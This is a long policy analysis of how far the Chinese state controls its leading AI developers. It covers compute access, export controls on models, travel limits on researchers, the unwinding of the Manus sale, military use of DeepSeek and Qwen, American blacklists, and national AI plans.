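The state doesn't have a monopoly on computing power, because Chinese developers can get it from several sellers. They can buy domestic chips from Huawei or Cambricon, rent from Alibaba's cloud, lease a data centre in Malaysia or buy smuggled chips. Nye and Sun's own figures weaken their argument, because they show that Alibaba spends 120 billion yuan a year on its own servers and cloud business and so doesn't depend on a city's vouchers. State-backed data centres also struggle to find customers, which is hard to reconcile with a state monopoly.

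Only the state can authorise imports of advanced foreign chips into the mainland, and in 2026 it withheld that permission from China's most valuable technology companies. It also influences the price of electricity, and it owns China Mobile and China Telecom, two of the big companies that rent out computing power. A young company with little money and no foreign data centre has fewer ways around these constraints than ByteDance does. Proactive alignment therefore explains small firms' choices about compute better than it explains Alibaba's.

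### Ordinary times and emergencies

Chinese officials don't ordinarily assign compute to developers. The exception is the H200 chip, which they rationed by comparing requests, picking companies and setting quantities. They could easily do more of this with the stock in Hong Kong, for example by letting one developer import 100,000 chips and refusing another. The favoured company would gain more than any voucher programme has offered.

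Taking chips that companies already own and giving them to a national project would be a much bigger step. Officials could take over a single 10,000-chip cluster by instructing its owner, without needing a national network, so the patchy links between data centres would be less of an obstacle than they seem. Mixed hardware would be more of a problem, because engineers who have built their software for Nvidia chips can't simply move a training run to Huawei's. The third of China's compute that is abroad is subject to other countries' laws, so foreign governments or data-centre owners could cut it off in the kind of crisis that would make Beijing want it.

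The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalised developer could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute if its best researchers left or it had to answer to a slow bureaucracy.

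## How does the state keep models, researchers and companies in China?

Chinese officials limit foreign travel by AI researchers and have ordered an American company to undo its purchase of a Chinese-founded start-up. Since October 2026, they have also made companies register exports of advanced AI technology. So far, officials have been stricter with people and companies than with models. Foreigners can still use Chinese models online and download new ones, and the export controls that two ministries proposed in October would give open releases a licence almost automatically.

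### The export catalogue and TikTok's algorithm

The main legal tool for keeping technology in China is an export catalogue, which the Ministry of Commerce draws up with the Ministry of Science and Technology. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export a technology on the catalogue's prohibited list, and they need a licence for one on the restricted list. They can export other technologies freely but have to register the contract.

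In August 2020 the ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms to the restricted list. The Trump administration was then trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, whose value depended heavily on the algorithm that chooses each user's videos. After the change, a buyer needed Beijing's permission to get that algorithm. No sale went through, though American court rulings and a change of president were also major reasons. When ByteDance gave up control of the American business in January 2026, it reportedly licensed the algorithm to the new owners rather than selling it.

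### Two years of tightening

The measures of 2025 and 2026 cover much more than one algorithm. Some are binding, while others are drafts or known only from unnamed sources.

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From early 2025 | Officials limit foreign travel by AI staff at private companies | Unpublished instructions, known from press reports |
| April 2026 | The planning agency, the NDRC, orders Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus | Binding order |
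| Early June 2026 | Authorities issue rules on overseas deals | Binding rules |
| June and July 2026 | The Ministry of Commerce discusses export limits with AI companies | Talks, known from unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | New exit rules take effect | In force |
| 16 October 2026 | Companies must register exports of 23 AI technologies | In force |
| 16 October 2026 | Two ministries propose adding those technologies to the export catalogue | Draft, open for comment until 15 November |

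### Researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information then reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. By July 2026 the state had expanded its travel curbs to "top AI talent at private firms", according to a headline carried with *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Chinese state bodies have long held the passports of officials and senior staff, but treating employees of private companies in a similar way was new.

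The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 lets a central government department stop a citizen from leaving China if it decides that the trip might endanger national security or interests. That wording is broad enough to cover an engineer who knows how a company trains its models, so the government didn't need a new law to keep such people in the country.

Travel limits may protect more know-how than export controls do. The people who trained a model can tell a new employer which experiments failed and how they rescued a failing training run, none of which is visible in published parameters. Travel limits are also harder to get around. A developer that can't import chips may rent them in Malaysia, but a researcher who can't leave has no comparable option.

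### Companies

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as online research. Its Chinese founders moved the business to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it at the end of that year for about $2 billion. The NDRC ordered the purchase undone in April 2026.

The most likely legal basis is the 2020 rules on security reviews of foreign investment. The office that runs these reviews is housed in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and can make an investor give up shares or assets even after a deal has closed. If the NDRC relied on those rules, it treated a company run from Singapore as a Chinese asset because its people and technology came from China.

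The Straits Times reported that officials were also investigating AI start-ups besides Manus that had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export control laws. The early June rules then tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. These steps make it much riskier for founders to build a product in China, move to Singapore and sell to an American company.

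The Manus order can return the shares and the money, but Meta's engineers may already have learned what they wanted from the code and the staff. The order probably does more to discourage future buyers, because an American company considering a similar purchase now has to allow for the chance that Beijing will cancel it months after closing.

Manus is also not a frontier developer like DeepSeek or Moonshot. It built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's. But if officials would go this far to stop the sale of Manus, they would almost certainly block the sale of DeepSeek.

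### The summer meetings

In June the Ministry of Commerce began about a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. NDRC officials also attended. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, and neither the agencies nor the companies commented.

Two of those people said the possible limits covered both closed and open models. Only one source said officials had also talked about making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

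A group of Chinese legal scholars had proposed something similar in May. Under their plan, published in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, developers would only have to file basic open-source tools with the authorities, but more advanced ones would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could be released publicly only within China, or not at all. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* pointed out during the summer that nothing had been decided, and advised businesses that depended on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider.

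### The October draft

The rules proposed on 16 October were milder. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry announced plans to add 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26.

The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Three things can bring a model or agent under the controls:

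- **Its training data.** Exports of models trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data most important to national security, would be prohibited. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence however small they were.
- **Its use.** Agents above a certain level of performance would need a licence. If they were mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, companies could not export them at all.
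- **Its size or ability.** The draft uses numerical limits, including 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters and a level of ability in the world's top ten.

These details come from *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The data rule could affect what developers train on, because a company that used core government data to improve its main model might never be able to license that model abroad. It would do better to use the data only in a separate model for Chinese customers.

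A model is likely to exceed the controls' size limit before their compute limit, because large models often use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). For example, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, might be trained on 30 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so this model would require 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. It would be well over the size limit but use less than a tenth of the compute limit. Two existing models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

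A developer could avoid the size limit by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten rule makes that less useful, but its effect depends on which ranking officials use. Kimi K3, for example, has ranked much higher on Artificial Analysis's index than on Arena. A model's rank also falls as competitors release better ones, so a model that needed a licence in the spring might not need one by the autumn.

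### What counts as an export

The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology leaves China. In published answers to reporters, the ministry's spokesperson applied this test to the main ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad. The table shows the results for a model on the restricted list.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website, API or online software service | Not a technology export |
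| As a small version running on a phone or laptop | Not a technology export |
| By downloading parameters that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-weight release | Export, with an automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs an ordinary licence |

The controls do not cover apps and APIs because these give users only answers. The parameters stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off a customer at any time. Foreign rivals can still copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Officials seem willing to accept this in return for the revenue and foreign users that online access brings.

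The exemption's wording covers restricted models, and the spokesperson did not extend it to prohibited ones. It is therefore unclear whether a company could offer foreigners an online service based on a model trained on core data.

It is also unclear how the rules apply to developers' use of foreign data centres. The spokesperson's example of a low-risk arrangement was a company's own overseas cloud, but Chinese companies rent many of the chips they use abroad. Putting a restricted model on servers rented from a Malaysian company might need an ordinary licence. A model trained entirely in Malaysia might not count as moving out of China, though officials could argue that the code and methods behind it did.

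### Open-weight models

The draft rules are surprisingly lenient on open releases, which give away what export controls normally protect. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the rules would exempt models that companies had already published and make future open releases eligible for automatic licences. The ministry calls this *ji bao ji chu*, roughly "out as soon as reported".

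Even under an automatic licence, the company has to tell the ministry before publishing a model. Officials can only intervene then, because nobody can recall a published model. The ministry would ordinarily let the release go ahead, but it could delay it by questioning whether the model qualified, or change the rules for the next one. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow now but is making clear that it can.

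The draft also contains two entries that officials could use against an open model with strong hacking skills. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to search for software vulnerabilities. Both entries seem aimed at specialised tools, but a general model that is good enough at programming can do the same things, and the ministry doesn't explain in its answers how it would distinguish the two.

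### What DeepSeek and MiniMax had to do

The catalogue is only a draft, but the duty to register took effect on the day the ministries announced it. It lasts until the final catalogue comes into force, and it includes exports that had begun but were not yet complete. Under the announcement, a company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

1. transfers ownership of it abroad
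2. licenses it for use abroad
3. lets a foreign party become its owner or the person who actually controls it
4. exports it in some other way for which the ministry has asked for registration.

The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then fills in an online form with details of itself, the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The form suits a contract between two companies better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and usually no price.

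Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. This took them at most six days. The report doesn't name the models or mention any conditions. The Chinese text refers only to completing registration formalities, though some English coverage, including *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), described the result as an approval. The announcement doesn't require companies to wait for permission after they register.

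The two cases show that open releases can go ahead quickly under the temporary system, but not what happens when officials object. State-affiliated media also had a reason to publicise easy cases, since the announcement had worried foreign users and investors.

### How companies softened the plan

The ministry had been consulting leading companies since the first half of 2026. Two lawyers from the Dacheng law firm who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The lawyers now wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

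Lawyers quoted by a state-affiliated account are unlikely to criticise the ministry, but the documents support their story. In July officials were reportedly considering limits on the most advanced open models, and the scholars had wanted to keep some of them in China altogether. The October draft has no ban based on a general model's overall ability, and it favours open release over private licensing to a foreign customer. As with the 2023 chatbot rules, the companies were pushing for something part of the government already favoured, because China's leaders promote open-source AI to gain influence abroad.

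### Why the state is doing this

The ministry's stated reasons are national security and keeping AI under human control. It says criminals or other non-state groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that other large economies have export controls too. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, gives China's own progress as another reason, since the country had little to protect when it mostly imported technology and now exports it as well.

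Anthropic's Mythos model made the security argument more urgent. Two sources told Reuters that the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. The security entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi said that China needed its own Mythos.

Anthropic's Mythos may have given Chinese officials a reason to keep Chinese models at home, by showing how valuable such a model could be to a government just as Washington was temporarily barring foreigners from it. Officials who expect Chinese companies to build something similar within a year would want a way to keep it in the country. Fear of Mythos itself would be a better reason to repair Chinese software than to keep Chinese models at home. Mythos can't be the original cause of the restrictions, however, because Anthropic announced it in April 2026, more than a year after the first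 reports of travel limits.

The controls may also be useful in bargaining with the United States. The two governments had recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to hold talks on AI. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade specialist Wendy Cutler said that the proposal showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might retaliate. The ministry denies that the controls target any country. A draft open for comment for a month would suit a government that wanted a concession to offer, but the ministry revises its catalogue regularly, so the timing is only weak evidence of that motive.

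Yuyuan Tantian is unusually direct about the long-term aim. It writes that export management should become a "state capability" that can identify and cut off particular transfers within a complicated web of global business. For that, officials need to know who is sending what to whom, and they will get this information from the registration forms.

### What it costs the companies

Online services should lose little, because they fall outside the controls. Companies that want to install their best closed models on foreign customers' machines have the most to lose. A bank in Singapore, for example, may refuse to send its data to a Chinese company's servers and want to run the model itself. Under the draft, a Chinese developer with a restricted model would need an ordinary licence for that sale, and an American competitor could win the customer during the delay.

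Uncertainty hurts Chinese AI companies even when officials approve everything. Developers choose open Chinese models partly because they are cheap and partly because nobody can take away a model once it has been downloaded. But businesses also want to know that they will get the next version. If enough customers follow Gradient Flow's advice and prepare a replacement, switching away from Chinese models will become easier.

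Start-ups also depend on foreign capital, which they often raise through holding companies abroad. An ordinary minority investment wouldn't trigger registration, because the technology's owner and controller would stay the same, but moving patents or model parameters into a Cayman Islands company could. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted by China Money Network, expects the registration requirement to affect cross-border investment and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

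The loss of foreign buyers may matter more than the paperwork. Venture investors make money when a start-up lists its shares or is sold, and the Manus order has made sales to American buyers unreliable. Companies can list in Hong Kong instead, as Zhipu and MiniMax have done. A smaller start-up that isn't ready to list has fewer choices, and investors will probably pay less for its shares.

Travel limits could also discourage the people China most wants to attract. A Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job at Moonshot now has to ask whether they could leave China again. Founders may have the same concern and start their companies abroad, before there is any Chinese technology to export.

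### Veto or command?

The state's control over AI developers has grown fastest at the border. Before 2025, employees of private AI companies could generally travel freely, and founders could move a company to Singapore with little fear that Beijing would intervene. Officials can now stop researchers at the airport and reverse the sale of a company.

The Manus order comes closest to a command, because the NDRC told the parties to reverse a deal they had already made. But it applied to an American buyer and a company that did not train frontier models. The state can only veto exports by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other developers, and the two publicly known registrations both ended with models going abroad.

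These developers have lost more from the state's veto over H200 chip imports than from most of its efforts to keep models, researchers and companies in China. In October, they wanted to keep publishing models, and the ministry let them. Travel limits are the exception, because they already restrict the developers' staff and the companies can do little about them.

Officials can use border controls to keep a researcher or a model in China, but not to make the researcher work well or to decide what the next model will do. The export system will face a harder test when a Chinese company wants to publish a model that officials consider as dangerous as Mythos. The ministry could then stop treating the licence as automatic, and the company would have to keep the model closed or defy an export ban.

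## Do the leading AI developers work for the military?

The Chinese army asks its suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but none of the main studies of its purchases describes either company winning a contract to supply one. The army can use the models without a contract because both companies publish the parameters for anyone to use. American officials say that both companies have also helped the army directly, but the officials have published almost no evidence for this.

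### A policy and how well it works

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of moving technology, people and contracts between civilian and military organisations. It grew out of an earlier policy, from 1978, in which Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Xi wants civilian companies and universities to strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

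In 2017 the Party set up a commission under Xi to direct the policy, but other bodies carry out much of it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the defence-industry agency and seven universities that specialise in military research. The PLA does much of its own buying and publishes many of its tenders (invitations to bid for a contract) on a procurement website.

Military-civil fusion has had some success. Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016 by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, raised money from two provincial governments and sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes this as one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied a complete military system. But the policy was already nine years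 old when Tengden was founded, and state arms makers still face little competition for major weapons. The policy shows what the Party wants from private companies, but not whether a particular company does it.

### What the law can compel

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work. Intelligence agencies may ask anyone for this help, and people who obstruct them face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The Cybersecurity Law requires internet companies to give the police and security agencies technical support. A 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has declared a defence mobilisation.

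Specialists disagree about how much these laws compel companies to do. In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the Party, although practical obstacles slow the army's adoption of civilian technology. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, makes the same argument about Alibaba in a statement, saying it "has no choice" but to hand over customers' data and information about software vulnerabilities (Moolenaar, 2025).

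The narrower reading relies on the text of the Intelligence Law, which covers help with intelligence work but not weapons development, and tells agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. In 2018 lawyers for Huawei told American regulators that Chinese law gave officials no power to make manufacturers plant back doors in their equipment. Critics replied that these limits mean little when the Party directs the courts. They are probably right, since a company that challenged a secret request would have no independent judge to hear its case.

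A 2021 case supports Moolenaar's point about vulnerabilities but also shows that companies don't always do what officials want. Since September of that year, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. An Alibaba engineer found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, and told the American foundation that maintains it. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not also promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

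The laws give the state a strong claim on a developer's data and finished models, but a much weaker one on its best work. A company can hand over customer records in an afternoon, and officials can easily check that it has. A new targeting system would take a skilled team many months, and a reluctant company could assign its weaker engineers or let the project fall behind schedule.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts

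The best public data on the army's AI suppliers come from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of the research centre CSET. They collected 2,857 PLA notices from January 2023 to December 2024 that announced the winners of AI-related contracts. They identified the notices through keyword searches and sorting by an OpenAI model, and a person settled cases where the two methods disagreed. Their definition of AI is broad and includes drones, simulators and data processing.

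In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The authors looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Number | Value of contracts, where disclosed | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

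Companies that reported no state ownership made up 72% of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only 26% of the disclosed money. Most were small, and 208 of the 243 had less than $10 million in registered capital. The true private share is probably lower, because the figures rely on companies' own disclosures and some companies almost certainly have hidden ties to the state.

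The study's discussion of the contract winners names none of China's ten frontier developers. The most successful private supplier was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for a speech-translation system. It was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that also trains language models. After it was sold in 2021, its ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. Tsinghua University, a shareholder in Zhipu, won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. The study does not connect Zhipu to that work.

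These data are fairly good evidence that the frontier developers were not major open suppliers of AI to the army in those two years. They are weaker evidence about small or secret work, because the dataset excludes classified contracts and the analysis does not cover the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only one contract. The dataset also ends a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so it misses the period in which the army became most interested in Chinese language models.

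The largest developers have little financial reason to seek this work. The contracts with disclosed values totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about 3.8 billion yuan. Alibaba plans to invest that much in cloud computing and AI every 11 days. Classified contracts may be larger, and a company could also accept military work to please officials, but an open connection to the PLA could cost it far more in foreign business than these contracts pay.

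### Tenders that ask for DeepSeek

After R1 came out, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) began naming DeepSeek in its tenders. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of procurement documents involving DeepSeek over six months. These are a tiny part of the army's purchasing, since its procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day.

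McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article based on thousands of procurement documents, give the most detailed examples:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a training system for cyberattacks that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. Its functions were to include "intelligent penetration".
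- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use with two models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling.
- In August 2025 a unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Other tenders asked for DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles and in propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

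A tender is good evidence of what a military unit wants, but it doesn't show that a supplier delivered the system, that the system worked or that soldiers now use it. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concluded that the army was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work. It based this on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a model, and contractors have reason to advertise military customers.

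In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour. According to Reuters, it runs on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 model was then only weeks old, so Norinco probably added a DeepSeek model to a vehicle it had already developed.

Military research papers are even weaker evidence. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. That speed would be more than 200 scenarios a second, so conventional simulation software may have done most of the processing.

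Cheung and Lau also describe a paper from an army academy that prefers DeepSeek's V3 to R1 for small drones because V3 is more compact. Both models have 671 billion parameters, and neither would fit on a small drone. If the summary is accurate, the researchers had probably not tried to install either one. They did find that V3 sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other military researchers worry about data leaks and openly published code.

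These documents suggest that middlemen, rather than DeepSeek itself, supply the army. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that sells servers with Huawei chips and is cleared for classified projects. A company like this can download the model, install it on its own servers and sell the army the whole system.

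### An army doesn't need the developer's help

The May 2025 tender shows that a military user may need little from the company that made a model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100 chips, and the laboratory had asked for 16. Its staff could download the model once, copy it to computers with no internet connection and train it further on secret documents without DeepSeek knowing.

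The model's name also makes it less clear who helped the army. "DeepSeek-70B" was probably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released alongside R1, which it had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If so, the laboratory wanted to use an American model modified by a Chinese company. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and Chinese arms makers had very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. Such use of Llama would not by itself show that Meta works for the Chinese army.

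A mention of a company's chips in military research also does not prove that the company cooperates with the military. Reuters found that 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the seven defence universities mentioned Nvidia's A100, while 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend hardware. Treating these mentions as proof of cooperation would make Nvidia look more deeply involved than Huawei.

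A developer that publishes its models helps the PLA, whether or not it means to. McFaul and Bresnick argue that advances in civilian AI will reach the PLA through open models as well as through contracts, and the tenders support this. But foreign militaries can download the same models, and nobody can keep track of all the versions. According to Luong, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026.

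Signs that a developer was directly helping the military would include a support contract, company engineers at a military site, or a version of its model that it had trained on military data. Military use of a model that the developer had kept private would also be a sign, unless the military had stolen a copy. None of the published tenders described here establishes any of these for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

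### What American officials allege

In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. An unnamed American official had made the same accusation that June, adding that the help went beyond open access to the models. If true, this means DeepSeek did more than release models that the military could use like anyone else, but the department has not published evidence that would let anyone check the claim. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

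In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets. According to TRT World, the memo also claimed that the company gave customers' IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records to the authorities and the PLA. The Financial Times could not verify any of these claims, and Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted that the memo did not identify the targets. Alibaba called the claims "completely false".

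American intelligence agencies may well have information that they can't publish without exposing their sources. But the officials work for a government that is competing with China, and the companies would have every reason to deny the accusations if they were true, so neither side's word settles the matter. Even if the memo is correct, the reported details about customer data and technical support don't show that Alibaba's researchers build AI models for the army.

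### What a place on an American list proves

People often cite two American government lists as proof of military ties, and one is the Commerce Department's Entity List. When the department added Zhipu in January 2025, it said the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The department's rules let officials list a company that poses a significant risk of acting against American security interests, so they don't have to show that it has already done military work.

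The Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies" has less effect on trade. It bars companies from American defence contracts and damages their reputations, but Fortune (2026) reported that it has few immediate legal consequences. On 8 June 2026 the department added 65 names and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The additions included Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent had been listed since 2025.

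The list covers companies that the Chinese military controls and companies that contribute to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. The law counts affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as one form of contribution. Tang (2026) reported in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* that the department relied on this ground to list Alibaba and also asserted that the company was affiliated with SASAC, the state-asset regulator.

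Alibaba sued in June. It said that it had an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC, and that every company in China, including American ones, had to comply with the ministry's rules. "A regulator is not an affiliate," it argued in its petition. If being regulated were enough, the Defense Department could list almost any software company in China. The department may have evidence of closer ties, such as joint research, but the grounds reported so far don't include any military use of Qwen.

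The SASAC test could also apply very broadly. The department described WuXi AppTec, which does research for drug makers, as "indirectly owned" by SASAC. SASAC appears to hold a small stake in Moonshot through investment funds, so Moonshot could qualify too under a broad enough reading of indirect ownership. Meeting the test would not show whether the army uses Moonshot's Kimi models.

Politics or bureaucratic disagreement may affect the list as well. The department released and retracted it twice before the final version, according to Caixin's *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Nio to Chinese Military-Linked List* (2026). A version that appeared briefly in February left out two Chinese memory chipmakers, and the June version restored them, though the facts about them are unlikely to have changed much in four months.

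Courts offer some protection against weak listings. In 2021 an American judge blocked Xiaomi's listing under an earlier law, after the Defense Department had relied partly on a state award to the founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. The drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025 but has appealed. Judges decide whether the department had enough evidence to satisfy a broad law, so a company can lose without having built anything for the army.

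Alibaba won a ruling in October 2026, but it concerned lobbying, and the company stayed on the US blacklist. The judge decided that the government could not deny defence contracts to companies just because their lobbyists also worked for Alibaba, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reported that Washington's most powerful lobbying firms had rushed to drop Alibaba and other blacklisted Chinese companies when a new law took effect. From 2027 the restrictions should also cover Alibaba's products when the Defense Department buys them through other suppliers.

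A company's absence from the lists is also weak evidence that it does no military work. McFaul and colleagues studied private companies and research institutions that had each won at least two military contracts, and found that the vast majority were not under American sanctions. The lists also include companies with no published military contract.

### Is there really "no evidence"?

An essay in The Cairo Review in June 2026 claimed there was "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. It contrasted these labs with American developers. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use models from several American developers, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

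The claim is too strong as worded. The State Department's statement and the White House memo are evidence, though outsiders can't check it, and the tenders show that DeepSeek's models already matter to the army. Huawei, a frontier developer, also complicates the claim, because military suppliers advertise its chips and military researchers use them. Huawei declined to comment when Reuters asked about military use of its chips.

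No public evidence shows DeepSeek or Alibaba assigning their own engineers to work on operations, as Anthropic does for the National Security Agency. If Chinese developers were doing a lot of ordinary military work, some of it should have appeared in the thousands of contracts and tenders that researchers have read. However, sensitive work would probably stay secret, and American companies are much freer to talk about their defence business. The missing evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that these companies are major military contractors, but it does little to show that they have never helped the military.

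It also isn't clear whether a Chinese developer could refuse to work for the military. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models became public in early 2026, but if DeepSeek turned down a request from the PLA, neither side would have much reason to reveal it. The PLA can also avoid such a dispute as long as DeepSeek keeps publishing models good enough for military purposes.

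## Does the state set the companies' research goals, and is there a national project to build general AI?

The Chinese government sets broad goals for how the country should use AI and rewards companies that follow them. There is no public sign that it tells DeepSeek or Moonshot what their researchers must try to build. The founders of at least four of the five leading start-ups themselves chose to pursue *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. State laboratories pursue it too, apparently with much less computing power. Specialists disagree about how much the leadership wants AGI, but there is no public evidence of a national project that pools the companies' researchers and chips.

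### What the national plans ask for

The 2017 AI plan set targets for the size of the AI industry as well as for research. According to the ChinAI Archive, the industry's core output was to reach 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and more than 1 trillion in 2030. George Washington University's *China AI Strategy* lists four principles behind the plan. Two are in tension, since the state is to concentrate resources on major AI projects while the market remains dominant and the government helps through planning and regulation.

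The government assigned one field to each of the first "national champions" under the plan: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The companies were already working in these fields, so the title mostly confirmed their existing choices. None was assigned large language models, which turned out to matter most. The government's AI "megaproject" was also modest, with a budget that ChinaTalk puts at about $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects.

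The "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mainly about the use of AI. The State Council wanted smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Companies can help meet these targets by selling cheap, reliable models, without training more capable ones.

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and running to 2030, gives AI far more prominence than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six. The plan's AI research topics include chips, basic software, model architectures, agents, cheaper training and interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers). These topics cover almost everything a frontier developer already does, so they give a company little guidance on what to change.

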